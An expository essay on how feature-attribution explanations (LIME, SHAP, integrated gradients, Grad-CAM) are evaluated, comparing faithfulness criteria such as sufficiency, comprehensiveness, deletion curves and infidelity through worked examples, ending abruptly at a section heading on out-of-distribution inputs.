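# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations: how features are chosen, how methods are compared, and what human judgement shows

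## What a feature attribution says and why it is hard to check

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. The parts might be pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or table columns such as income and the number of missed payments in a loan application. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count attribution among the dominant ways people deal with complex predictive models. The scores take seconds or minutes to produce, but it is much harder to find out whether they are right.

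The model in most of this work is a classifier, a function that takes an input x with d features, x₁ to x_d, and picks one class from a fixed list. It computes a score for every class, often a probability, and predicts the class with the highest score. S(x) is the score of the predicted class. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "wolf" with S(x) = 0.9. An attribution method holds the model and the photograph fixed and returns d numbers, one per pixel, which software usually draws over the photograph as a heat map. The numbers apply only to that photograph, since the classifier may use quite different features in another.

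### Six ways of scoring features

Three common methods use derivatives. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores each pixel by the size of the gradient, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. In a linear model these derivatives are the model's weights, but in a deep network they are the weights of a linear approximation that holds only near the image in question. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows the problem with a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the model's only feature gets no credit.

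Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference value x′ for each feature (for images, typically black), moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to S(x) − S(x′), and in the one-feature example x gets the full 1.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for convolutional image networks. The method uses gradients further inside the model, at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of coarse maps, each recording where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. It then stretches the result, a 14 × 14 grid in the networks of the time, over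 the photograph.

The other three methods remove features and measure how the output changes. Leave-one-out removes a single feature and records the fall in the score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) did this with words and with units inside the network, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes the image version as S(x) minus S(x with xᵢ set to 0). *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes how leave-one-out can miss features that matter. If two features do the same job and the model needs only one of them, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

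SHAP avoids this by removing features in combination. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the expected prediction. A feature's score is its average change over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one.

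*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which fits a small model to the classifier's behaviour near the input being explained. For an image, LIME greys out random selections of patches, records the classifier's output for each version, and fits a linear model to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. Each patch's score is its weight in the linear model.

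### From scores to a relevant set

Ten thousand scores are too many for a person to read, and many tests of an explanation need a yes or no for each feature. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the usual rule is to keep the k features with the highest scores. These form the relevant set, which is the explanation's stated reason for the prediction.

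Keeping only the top k features as the relevant set is simple, but it discards much of the information in the scores. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and an attribution of the refusal gives missed payments 0.40, debt 0.35, age of account 0.05 and income −0.30. With k = 2, the relevant set is missed payments and debt. With k = 3, it also includes age of account, which is treated the same as the other two though it hardly mattered. Income counted strongly against refusal, but it is left out until k = 4 unless features are ranked by absolute value, which puts it third.

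No principle determines k, the number of features an explanation includes. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, leave the choice to the user's application, and in their own experiments they test a range of values and plot the results as a curve. LIME includes a limit on the number of features, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at ten patches when explaining images and six words when showing text explanations to volunteers. These choices concern readers' patience more than the model.

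### Why there is no answer key

People can check a classifier's accuracy by labelling photographs and counting its mistakes, but nobody can label its reasons in the same way. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) say there is no ground truth because establishing one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation was meant to reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a similar point about human judges in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

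The owner of a neural network can inspect every weight and multiplication, but millions of multiplications do not give a person understandable reasons for an output. Even a function that fits on one line does not settle how to divide the credit among its inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and both reference values at 0. The output rises from 0 at the reference values to 1 at the input. Integrated gradients credits all of this change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path between them. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output changes only when the second feature is added, and each feature comes second in half of the possible orders. Leave-one-out gives each feature 1, because setting either to 0 brings the output down to 0, so the two scores add up to twice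 the change. All three calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring its answer to the Shapley answer is somewhat subjective.

The same happens with larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Anyone testing an attribution therefore has to work without knowing either what the model does or what the scores measure about it.

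Researchers can avoid the problem by using models simple enough that the reasons for their predictions are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence about LIME on small text models, but we can only guess whether it carries over to deep networks. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers studying such networks resort to proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

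### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on a given input. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the features people would name. Both come in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that complete faithfulness is unattainable because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

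An image classifier can rely on the background rather than the animal it is meant to identify. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained such a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Its mistakes included labelling a husky in the snow as a wolf.

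Imagine two heat-maps of that photograph. One lights up the snow and leaves the dog dark. It is faithful, because snow is what the classifier goes by, and most people would call it a poor reason for seeing a wolf. The other traces the dog's muzzle and ears, which looks entirely sensible and is false. With a better classifier, one that did look at the animal, the verdicts on faithfulness would swap. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, lay out the combinations in a similar way:

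| | Classifier relies on the snow | Classifier relies on the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-map marks the snow | faithful, implausible | unfaithful, implausible |
| Heat-map marks the animal | unfaithful, plausible | faithful, plausible |

A heat-map shows which part of an image the attribution method highlights, but not whether the model relied on that part. If it highlights the snow, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault. If it highlights the animal, the method may have found what the model relied on, or it may be doing little more than tracing outlines, which would highlight the animal whatever the classifier did.

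Wang and Wang also measured how badly a popular test, the pointing game, can score an exact explanation. The test checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which each pixel's contribution is known exactly because it is the pixel's weight times its value. When they raised the weight of the top left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits, accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game result dropped from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exact both times. The example is a little unfair, because a pixel that raises all ten scores equally does not affect which digit wins, and a person who wants to know why the model chose 7 over 1 could ignore it. But the pointing game would penalize a faithful explanation just as much if the corner pixel did decide the class.

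Classifiers that were not rigged can also rely on backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match pictures with text, remain vulnerable to links between objects and their surroundings. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a river bird, by the water around it, and mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah while its heat-map highlights the animal.

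Attributions can become much more plausible even when the model's accuracy barely improves. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds, added shortcuts such as a coloured square that revealed the class, and trained networks to keep their attributions on the clothing. Average plausibility, by their measure, rose by up to 14 percentage points, while average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points.

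### Three questions

Evaluations often mix up whether an explanation describes the model, whether people find it convincing, and whether it helps them do something, such as catch a wrong answer or pick the better of two models. Relying only on anecdotal examples makes these questions easy to confuse, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found that one in three papers that introduce a method evaluate it only that way.

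An explanation can help people without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show this. It highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users see that the punctuation looks silly, distrust those answers, and do better at their task. They do better because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though none of the highlighting reflects how the classifier reached its answer.

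The explanations of the husky classifier were both helpful and accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were useful because they were implausible, which exposed the model's bad reason for its predictions. No comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. Ribeiro and colleagues could confirm the students' conclusion only because they had planted the snow cue themselves.

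Which question matters most depends on who is asking. A developer looking for a feature the model should not use needs faithfulness above all, because an unfaithful heat-map leads them to fix the wrong thing. A clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence has the same need. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, holds that an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others, and that looking at the heat-map cannot establish whether it does. An auditor also has to choose a test, which is difficult because formal criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

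In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send them a notice of the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues note that the federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 but that the requirement still stands. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest shares. The notice is therefore a top-k relevant set. It has to be useful, so that the applicant can correct an error or apply again with a better chance, and it has to be faithful, because the law also aims to deter discrimination. Otherwise, a lender whose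 model relied on a protected characteristic could name an innocuous factor instead, and the applicant would find the notice plausible.

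## Deciding what makes a set of features the right one

Calling a relevant set the reason for a prediction can mean at least two things. The features may be enough to produce the prediction without the others, or the prediction may fail when they are gone. A very small model shows how far apart these meanings are, since anyone can compute its score for every combination of features:

S = 0.6 × (A or B) + 0.4 × (C and D)

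Each bracket is worth 1 if true and 0 if false. For example, a film review might contain the words "great" (A), "superb" (B), "never" (C) and "dull" (D). The score for "positive" rises by 0.6 if the review contains "great", "superb" or both, and by 0.4 if it contains both "never" and "dull". This review has all four words, so S(x) = 1. A removed word counts as 0 here, but on real inputs the choice of reference value affects all these calculations.

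### Enough, or needed

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that classify text, gave the two meanings their usual formulas. In these, x_R is the input with only the features in the set R kept, and x∖R is the input with those features removed. S is always the model's score for the class it originally predicted.

sufficiency(R) = S(x) − S(x_R), where low is good

comprehensiveness(R) = S(x) − S(x∖R), where high is good

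Sufficiency tests the claim that R is enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the prediction depended on R.

Keeping only "great" leaves a score of 0.6, so {A} has a sufficiency of 0.4. Keeping only "never" leaves nothing, so {C} has a sufficiency of 1, the worst possible value. Comprehensiveness reverses the order. Without "great" the score stays at 1, because "superb" does the same job, and {A} gets 0. Without "never" the score falls to 0.6, and {C} gets 0.4. For each size of set, the winners are:

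| Size | Best under sufficiency | Best under comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A} or {B}: 0.4 | {C} or {D}: 0.4 |
| 2 | every pair except {C, D}: 0.4 | {A, B}: 0.6 |
| 3 | {A, C, D} or {B, C, D}: 0 | {A, B, C} or {A, B, D}: 1 |

Among sets of three words, the best under one criterion are the worst under the other. Keeping the full score requires retaining one word of praise and both words of "never dull", while destroying it requires removing both words of praise and one word of "never dull". The criteria will tend to conflict like this wherever a model has more evidence than it needs for a prediction or combines features that count only together.

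DeYoung and colleagues apply the formulas to the k words with the highest attribution scores, where k is the average number of words that people marked as evidence in each dataset. They also apply them to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. On film reviews, LIME's averaged comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.129 for attention weights (the model's internal weighting of words), yet the attention weights agreed better with the words people had marked. DeYoung and colleagues say it is an open question whether their two formulas are the best measures of faithfulness.

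### Testing a whole ranking

Insertion and deletion curves avoid the choice of k by using every k. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced them for images. The deletion curve records the score as pixels disappear in order of attribution, highest first. The insertion curve starts from a blurred image and records the score as pixels return in the same order. If R_k is the set of the k highest-ranked features, the areas under the curves are, up to details of how one sums them:

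deletion = 1/(d + 1) × Σ S(x∖R_k), for k from 0 to d, where low is good

insertion = 1/(d + 1) × Σ S(x_{R_k}), for k from 0 to d, where high is good

Deletion tests whether removing the top-ranked features quickly destroys the evidence for the class, and insertion tests whether restoring them quickly brings it back. They amount to comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged over all set sizes, so they conflict in the same way. In the film review, the order A, C, D, B gives the best insertion area of any order (0.64) but the worst deletion area (also 0.64). The order C, A, B, D gives the best deletion area (0.44) but the worst insertion area (also 0.44).

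A milder version of this appears with real images. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), spread-out heat maps do better on insertion because they bring in secondary evidence early, while sharp ones do better on deletion. The paper favours deletion because its curve starts at the real image and so tests the model close to it. But deletion also ends at a blank image, so that argument covers only the first part of the curve. Some studies stop early. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions cut-offs at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels.

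### Testing the sizes of the scores

All four of these measures ignore how large the attribution scores are and use only their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the sizes. Infidelity treats an attribution φ as a forecast. When the input changes from x to x − I, the score should fall by the sum of each feature's change times its attribution, and infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast:

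infidelity(φ) = average over I of [Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (S(x) − S(x − I))]²

In the film review, removing words should lower the score by the sum of their attributions. Leave-one-out gives A and B 0 each and C and D 0.4 each, while the Shapley values are 0.3 each for A and B and 0.2 each for C and D. If the test removes one word at a time, leave-one-out predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0, against 0.065 for Shapley. If the test removes two words at a time, leave-one-out predicts no drop when "great" and "superb" are removed, though the score drops by 0.6. It also predicts a drop of 0.8 when "never dull" is removed, though the actual drop is 0.4. Over all six pairs, its infidelity is 0.087, against 0.007 for Shapley.

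Yeh and colleagues prove the general result that finding the attribution with the least infidelity is a least-squares problem whose solution depends on the changes the tester picks. The solution is the gradient for tiny changes to single features, leave-one-out for removing single features, and Shapley values for removing random sets of features with a particular weight for each set size. They present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. It also means that readers can learn little from a low infidelity unless they know which changes the tester used.

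### Averaging over every set

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, a close relative, judge a feature by what it adds to sets of other features. For a set T that does not contain feature i, the marginal contribution of i is v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), where v(T) is the score with only T present. Both values average this quantity over every possible T:

Shapley: φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

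Banzhaf: βᵢ = 1/2^(d−1) × Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The Shapley weight is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in T come before feature i. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes Shapley as an average over orderings and Banzhaf as an average over subsets. Shapley gives each size of T the same total weight. Because Banzhaf instead weights every set equally, medium-sized sets get most of the total weight, as there are more of them.

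*WeightedSHAP* (2022) splits the Shapley value by the number of features already present. Doing this for the film review shows where the earlier disagreement comes from:

| Features already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Shapley (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B adds | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C or D adds | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For single features, sufficiency uses only the column for 0, and comprehensiveness, like leave-one-out, uses only the column for 3. Shapley weights all four columns equally. This is a reasonable compromise, but still a choice, and someone who wants to know what happens when a word is removed from the full review needs only the column for 3.

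The Banzhaf values here are also 0.3 and 0.2, because each bracket involves only two features. With a third word of praise, E, in the first bracket, Shapley would give A, B and E 0.2 each, which adds up to the bracket's 0.6, while Banzhaf would give them 0.15 each, which adds up to only 0.45. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the total as Shapley values do, but that they can be computed quickly on decision trees and often rank features in much the same way. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) argues for using Banzhaf values on tree models.

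RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues published with their two curves, comes close to a Banzhaf value. It repeatedly hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. Unlike a Banzhaf value, the score doesn't subtract the average output when the pixel is hidden. If RISE kept each word of the review with probability one half, A would get 0.70 and C 0.65. The order is the same as Banzhaf's, but a reader of the heat map would hardly see a difference between A and C.

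### Searching for the best set

After choosing a criterion, researchers still have to find the set of features that does best on it. There are more than ten billion ways to choose 10 words out of 50. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) could check every set only for short texts, typically of ten words or fewer.

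The top-k rule avoids the search by taking the k features that an attribution scores highest. How well this works depends on the attribution and on k. In the film review, the top two features by Shapley value are {A, B}, which is the best pair under comprehensiveness and tied for best under sufficiency. The top two by leave-one-out are {C, D}, which is the worst pair under sufficiency and tied for worst under comprehensiveness. At k = 3, the top features by Shapley value are A, B and either C or D, a set that is best under comprehensiveness but worst under sufficiency.

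Greedy addition builds the set one feature at a time, adding whichever feature improves the criterion most, so it can miss gains that require adding two features together. For sufficiency, it takes "great" first and reaches 0.6. No single word then improves the score, because "superb" is redundant and "never" and "dull" add nothing alone. A search that stops when nothing helps returns {A}. One that continues, breaking ties alphabetically, reaches {A, B, C} and still scores 0.6, while {A, C, D} would score 1. For comprehensiveness, greedy search fails on the two words of praise. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the search must start with "never" or "dull" and can never return {A, B}, the best pair.

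Beam search keeps several partial sets at each step. With a beam of two, a search for the most comprehensive pair keeps {C} and {D} and fails just as greedy search does. With a beam of three, it also keeps {A} or {B} and finds {A, B} at the next step. A wider beam helps only if it keeps part of the best set until the rest is added, which is less likely when three or four features matter only together. Local search starts from a set of the required size and swaps features in and out. Swapping C for B turns {A, C} into {A, B} in one move.

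Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a set of features that almost always keeps the prediction the same when those features are held fixed. As Hase and colleagues describe it, Anchors fixes a candidate set, samples variations of everything else and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. It favours sets that apply to many of the sampled inputs, and it combines beam search with a procedure that draws more samples for promising candidates. Suppose the review counts as positive above 0.5, and each word outside the set is present half the time. Fixing "great" keeps the class every time. Fixing both "never" and "dull" keeps it 75% of the time, as often as fixing nothing. The rule is therefore "great" or "superb", and it leaves out the 0.4 that "never dull" contributed because that contribution never decides the class.

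Hase and colleagues compared these approaches on text classifiers, usually allowing each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Random search, which draws random sets and keeps the best, beat LIME's top-k sets on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points. LIME beat random search in most comparisons on comprehensiveness. Only their own parallel local search consistently beat random search. It runs ten searches from random starting sets and accepts a change only if it improves the criterion. The controlled budget makes this a fair comparison of search procedures, but the results are less informative about LIME because it does not optimise sufficiency.

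### Judging an explanation by the score that produced it

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone should use LIME or SHAP if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, since one can search directly for the ranking with the best score. They used beam search to find the ranking with the largest difference between averaged comprehensiveness and averaged sufficiency, testing it on a sentiment classifier with sentences averaging 19 words. The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random rankings. With a beam size of one, it still scored 0.697 and took less than a tenth of LIME's running time.

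A search could find quirks of the metric instead of good explanations, so Zhou and Shah checked for this in several ways. On four related metrics that the search had not optimised, its explanations came first on one and were competitive on most of the others. When they shuffled the rankings with random noise, the scores of the search's explanations fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed highest, which suggests that the search had not depended on a few unusual combinations of words. They conclude that people should use the search.

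A high score after optimisation shows only that the search worked, and a lead over LIME on the same score shows only that LIME solves a different problem. Neither is new evidence of faithfulness. Zhou and Shah point out that a classifier has no access to the correct labels in its accuracy test, whereas an explanation method can run every calculation that a removal metric will later run. Once an explanation is optimised for a metric, that metric defines what counts as a good explanation, so evidence for the explanation must come from something that was not available to the search, such as a planted ground truth or a measurable benefit to the person using the explanation.

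When Hase and colleagues trained models on texts with most of the words removed, random search could no longer find such comprehensive sets, and its scores fell on all the datasets, by up to 24 points. Their explanation is that a model without this training reacts erratically to text with words missing, which makes it easier to find sets that push its confidence to 0 or 1. The scores a search achieves may therefore partly reflect these erratic reactions.

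### Different questions or bad measurements

Shanklin and colleagues offer the most developed account of why the criteria conflict. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if there is some model, some input and some pair of explanations that they put in opposite orders. "Great" and "never" are such a pair for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They construct a model with four features and a full score of 20 in which three criteria each pick a different winner:

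| Top two features of the explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals do not depend on a model that behaves strangely.

Shanklin and colleagues then split each criterion into comparisons (which altered inputs to try), an assessment (which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour) and an aggregation (how to combine the results). Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, with R removed, and rewards a fall in the score. Deletion rewards the same thing but averages it over many sets. Infidelity rewards an accurate forecast of the model's response. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of a fixed size and correlates the falls in score with the summed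 attributions. Eight criteria can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The form excludes tests that retrain the model or use its responses to choose the comparisons, so it excludes any search for the most damaging change.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. They think researchers disagree mainly because an explanation leaves its claim about the model unstated, not because they have rival concepts of faithfulness or measure the same quantity with different errors. All eight criteria test whether that claim is true, but the claim can be read in more than one way. A list of words could mean "these are enough" or "the prediction depended on these", and a row of scores could be a forecast or just a ranking. The explanation's purpose has to determine which reading applies.

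The argument from the film review seems to me unnecessary to dispute: there, every number is exact, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness still disagree.

Measurement error cannot explain that. The claim of a shared standard is weaker, because the framework includes only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs. This excludes from the start the rival view that faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation.

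Shanklin and colleagues use the Wells Fargo procedure for credit-refusal notices as their test case. The procedure ranks factors by their Shapley shares of the gap between the applicant and a reference profile. They show that this is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation, then ask which parts of that criterion are justified for credit-refusal notices.

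The setting does help in choosing the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show applicants where they fell short. Both points favour a profile close to the approval threshold. One example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow for such a profile, but their illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

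Choosing the right features is harder when an effect depends on several of them together. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two features, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

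This is the same situation as in the "never dull" bracket. The "great or superb" bracket shows why leave-one-out is not a general remedy, because it gives no credit to either of two factors when each would trigger the same penalty on its own. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not recommend a replacement. They narrow the choice of reference profile, but leave the treatment of shared effects to whoever can say what the notice is mainly for.

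The opposing view is that some criteria are poor measures, and there is good evidence for it. Wang and Wang masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the order given by Grad-CAM and then in random order. The classifier's performance fell faster with the random order, which made it the better explanation by the deletion criterion, even though a random order explains nothing about the model. Yeh and colleagues observe that deleting scattered pixels removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels remain. If so, the classifier was probably reacting more to the speckled images than to the loss of evidence.

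A related metric in Zhou and Shah's experiments has a similar fault. It measures how steadily the model's score rises as words are restored from least to most important. Random rankings did best, with 0.599, and Zhou and Shah judge the metric fundamentally flawed. A likely reason is that a good ranking restores many irrelevant words first, which makes the score fluctuate rather than rise, while a random ranking spreads out the important words, so the score rises more steadily.

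Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that comprehensiveness scores can be inflated. They wrapped a classifier of film reviews in a program that detects whether its input is a whole review, only the highlighted words or only the leftover words. For whole reviews, the program returns the original prediction and explanation. For leftovers, it returns no confidence in the predicted class. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the unwrapped model.

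Hsia and colleagues conclude that such metrics are unfit to guide research. But the wrapped program is a different model, and removing the highlighted words does destroy its confidence, which comprehensiveness measures correctly. The comparison is irrelevant to the reviews people care about, because nobody gives a film-review classifier reviews with those words removed. Shanklin and colleagues' framework can describe this fault as an unjustified choice of comparisons, but would not have detected it.

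When two criteria disagree, two checks can help show whether they measure different things or one of them is faulty. The first is to compute both exactly on a model simple enough to understand fully. If they still disagree, as they do on the film review, they are measuring different things. The second is to include an explanation that is wrong under any definition, such as a random one. A criterion that regularly ranks it above an informative explanation is faulty for any purpose. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, designed a related check for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using classifiers trained on random punctuation with random labels. No token or position carries any information about the class, so an attribution method that keeps favouring a particular token or position should score badly. Even in this test, the correct attribution is only partly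 known, because a classifier that performs at chance may still respond to particular tokens.

Testing explanations against planted ground truth is more demanding, but it also assumes a particular definition of the right features. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels and then inserted a sentence that revealed the label, so that a model could succeed only by using it. When they added a sentence only to positive reviews, their optimised explanations recovered 92% of the planted words, against 84% for LIME. When they added a favourable sentence to positive reviews and an unfavourable one to negative reviews, the figure dropped to 67%, below LIME's 72% and the plain gradient's 70%, although the gradient had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency of any method except random ranking. Zhou and Shah attribute the drop to the effect of removing the planted sentence from a positive review,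 which made it look like a negative review in the first setup but not in the second. Explanations chosen by a removal criterion can therefore do badly on a planted test, because the criterion measures how the prediction changes when words are removed, while the test measures whether the explanation finds the words the model had to use.

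## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

Removal tests need the model's score for an input with some features missing, but most models cannot score an incomplete input. A classifier for 224 × 224 colour photographs takes 150,528 numbers and cannot run on fewer. Testers therefore fill the removed positions with a reference value, and the result depends on that value as well as on the features. In the film review, 0 worked as the reference value because it meant that a word was absent. But a pixel value of 0 means black, and an income of 0 means that the applicant earns nothing.

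### The options and what they assume

| Replacement | What goes in the gap | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | 0 in every removed position | The model treats 0 as no evidence |
| Average | The mean colour, or the mean of the table column | A typical value carries no evidence |
| Blur or local average | A smoothed version of the same area | The evidence is in fine detail, not in colour or broad shape |
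| Noise | Random values | The model ignores random texture |
| Inpainting | A guess based on the surrounding pixels | The guess does not put the evidence back |
| Samples from data | Values from other real inputs, averaging the scores | Sampled and kept values make a realistic combination |
| Masking inside a transformer | Nothing, because the model skips those parts | The model copes with gaps |

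Black is a popular fill colour because inputs near zero have little effect in a very simple model. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that this reasoning fails when the model has constant terms or only part of the image is black. They ran LIME on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with eight different fill colours and compared the top features for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would.

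Some replacements leave much of the feature in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each patch of an image with its own average colour hid less from a classifier than filling every patch with the same colour, whichever colour that was. The gap widened with smaller patches, which are more uniform and so closer to their average colour.

Replacing a removed feature with a value sampled from the dataset suits tabular data, but it can create impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Sampling only from applicants who are similar in the kept columns avoids this, but the sampled values then partly preserve the information that was supposed to be removed.

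Vision transformers allow something closer to real removal. They cut an image into patches and turn each into a vector, called a token, that also records the patch's position. Jain and colleagues drop the tokens for the removed patches and run the model on the rest. Convolutional networks can't leave patches out this way because they slide filters across a complete grid.

### Features that already equal the reference value

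Suppose a lender's approval score falls by 1.5 for each missed payment, and an applicant has missed none. With a reference value of 0, removing the feature replaces 0 with 0, so the score does not change and leave-one-out gives the feature 0. Shapley values and integrated gradients also give it 0, because the first averages marginal contributions that are all 0 and the second multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0. A clean payment record therefore cannot appear among the reasons for approval, even if it was the main one. If the reference value is the column average, say two missed payments, the same record gets an attribution of +3.

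Removal tests also miss the importance of features that already match the replacement value. Suppose a classifier recognises a crow by its black feathers, and a deletion test replaces removed pixels with black. An attribution that ranks the feather pixels first scores badly, because its first deletions leave the image unchanged. An attribution method that uses black as its own reference value ranks those pixels last and scores well, because it overlooks the same pixels as the test.

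Changing the reference value changes which features the test misses. A white reference misses snow, and blurring barely alters flat areas such as snow. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that inpainting fails in a similar way on the husky classifier. When the test removes the snow, a generative model paints snow back in, and when the test removes the dog, the model paints more snow, which adds evidence for "wolf". Averaging over many sampled values is safer, because a feature then automatically scores zero only if every sample matches it.

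### Inputs unlike the training data

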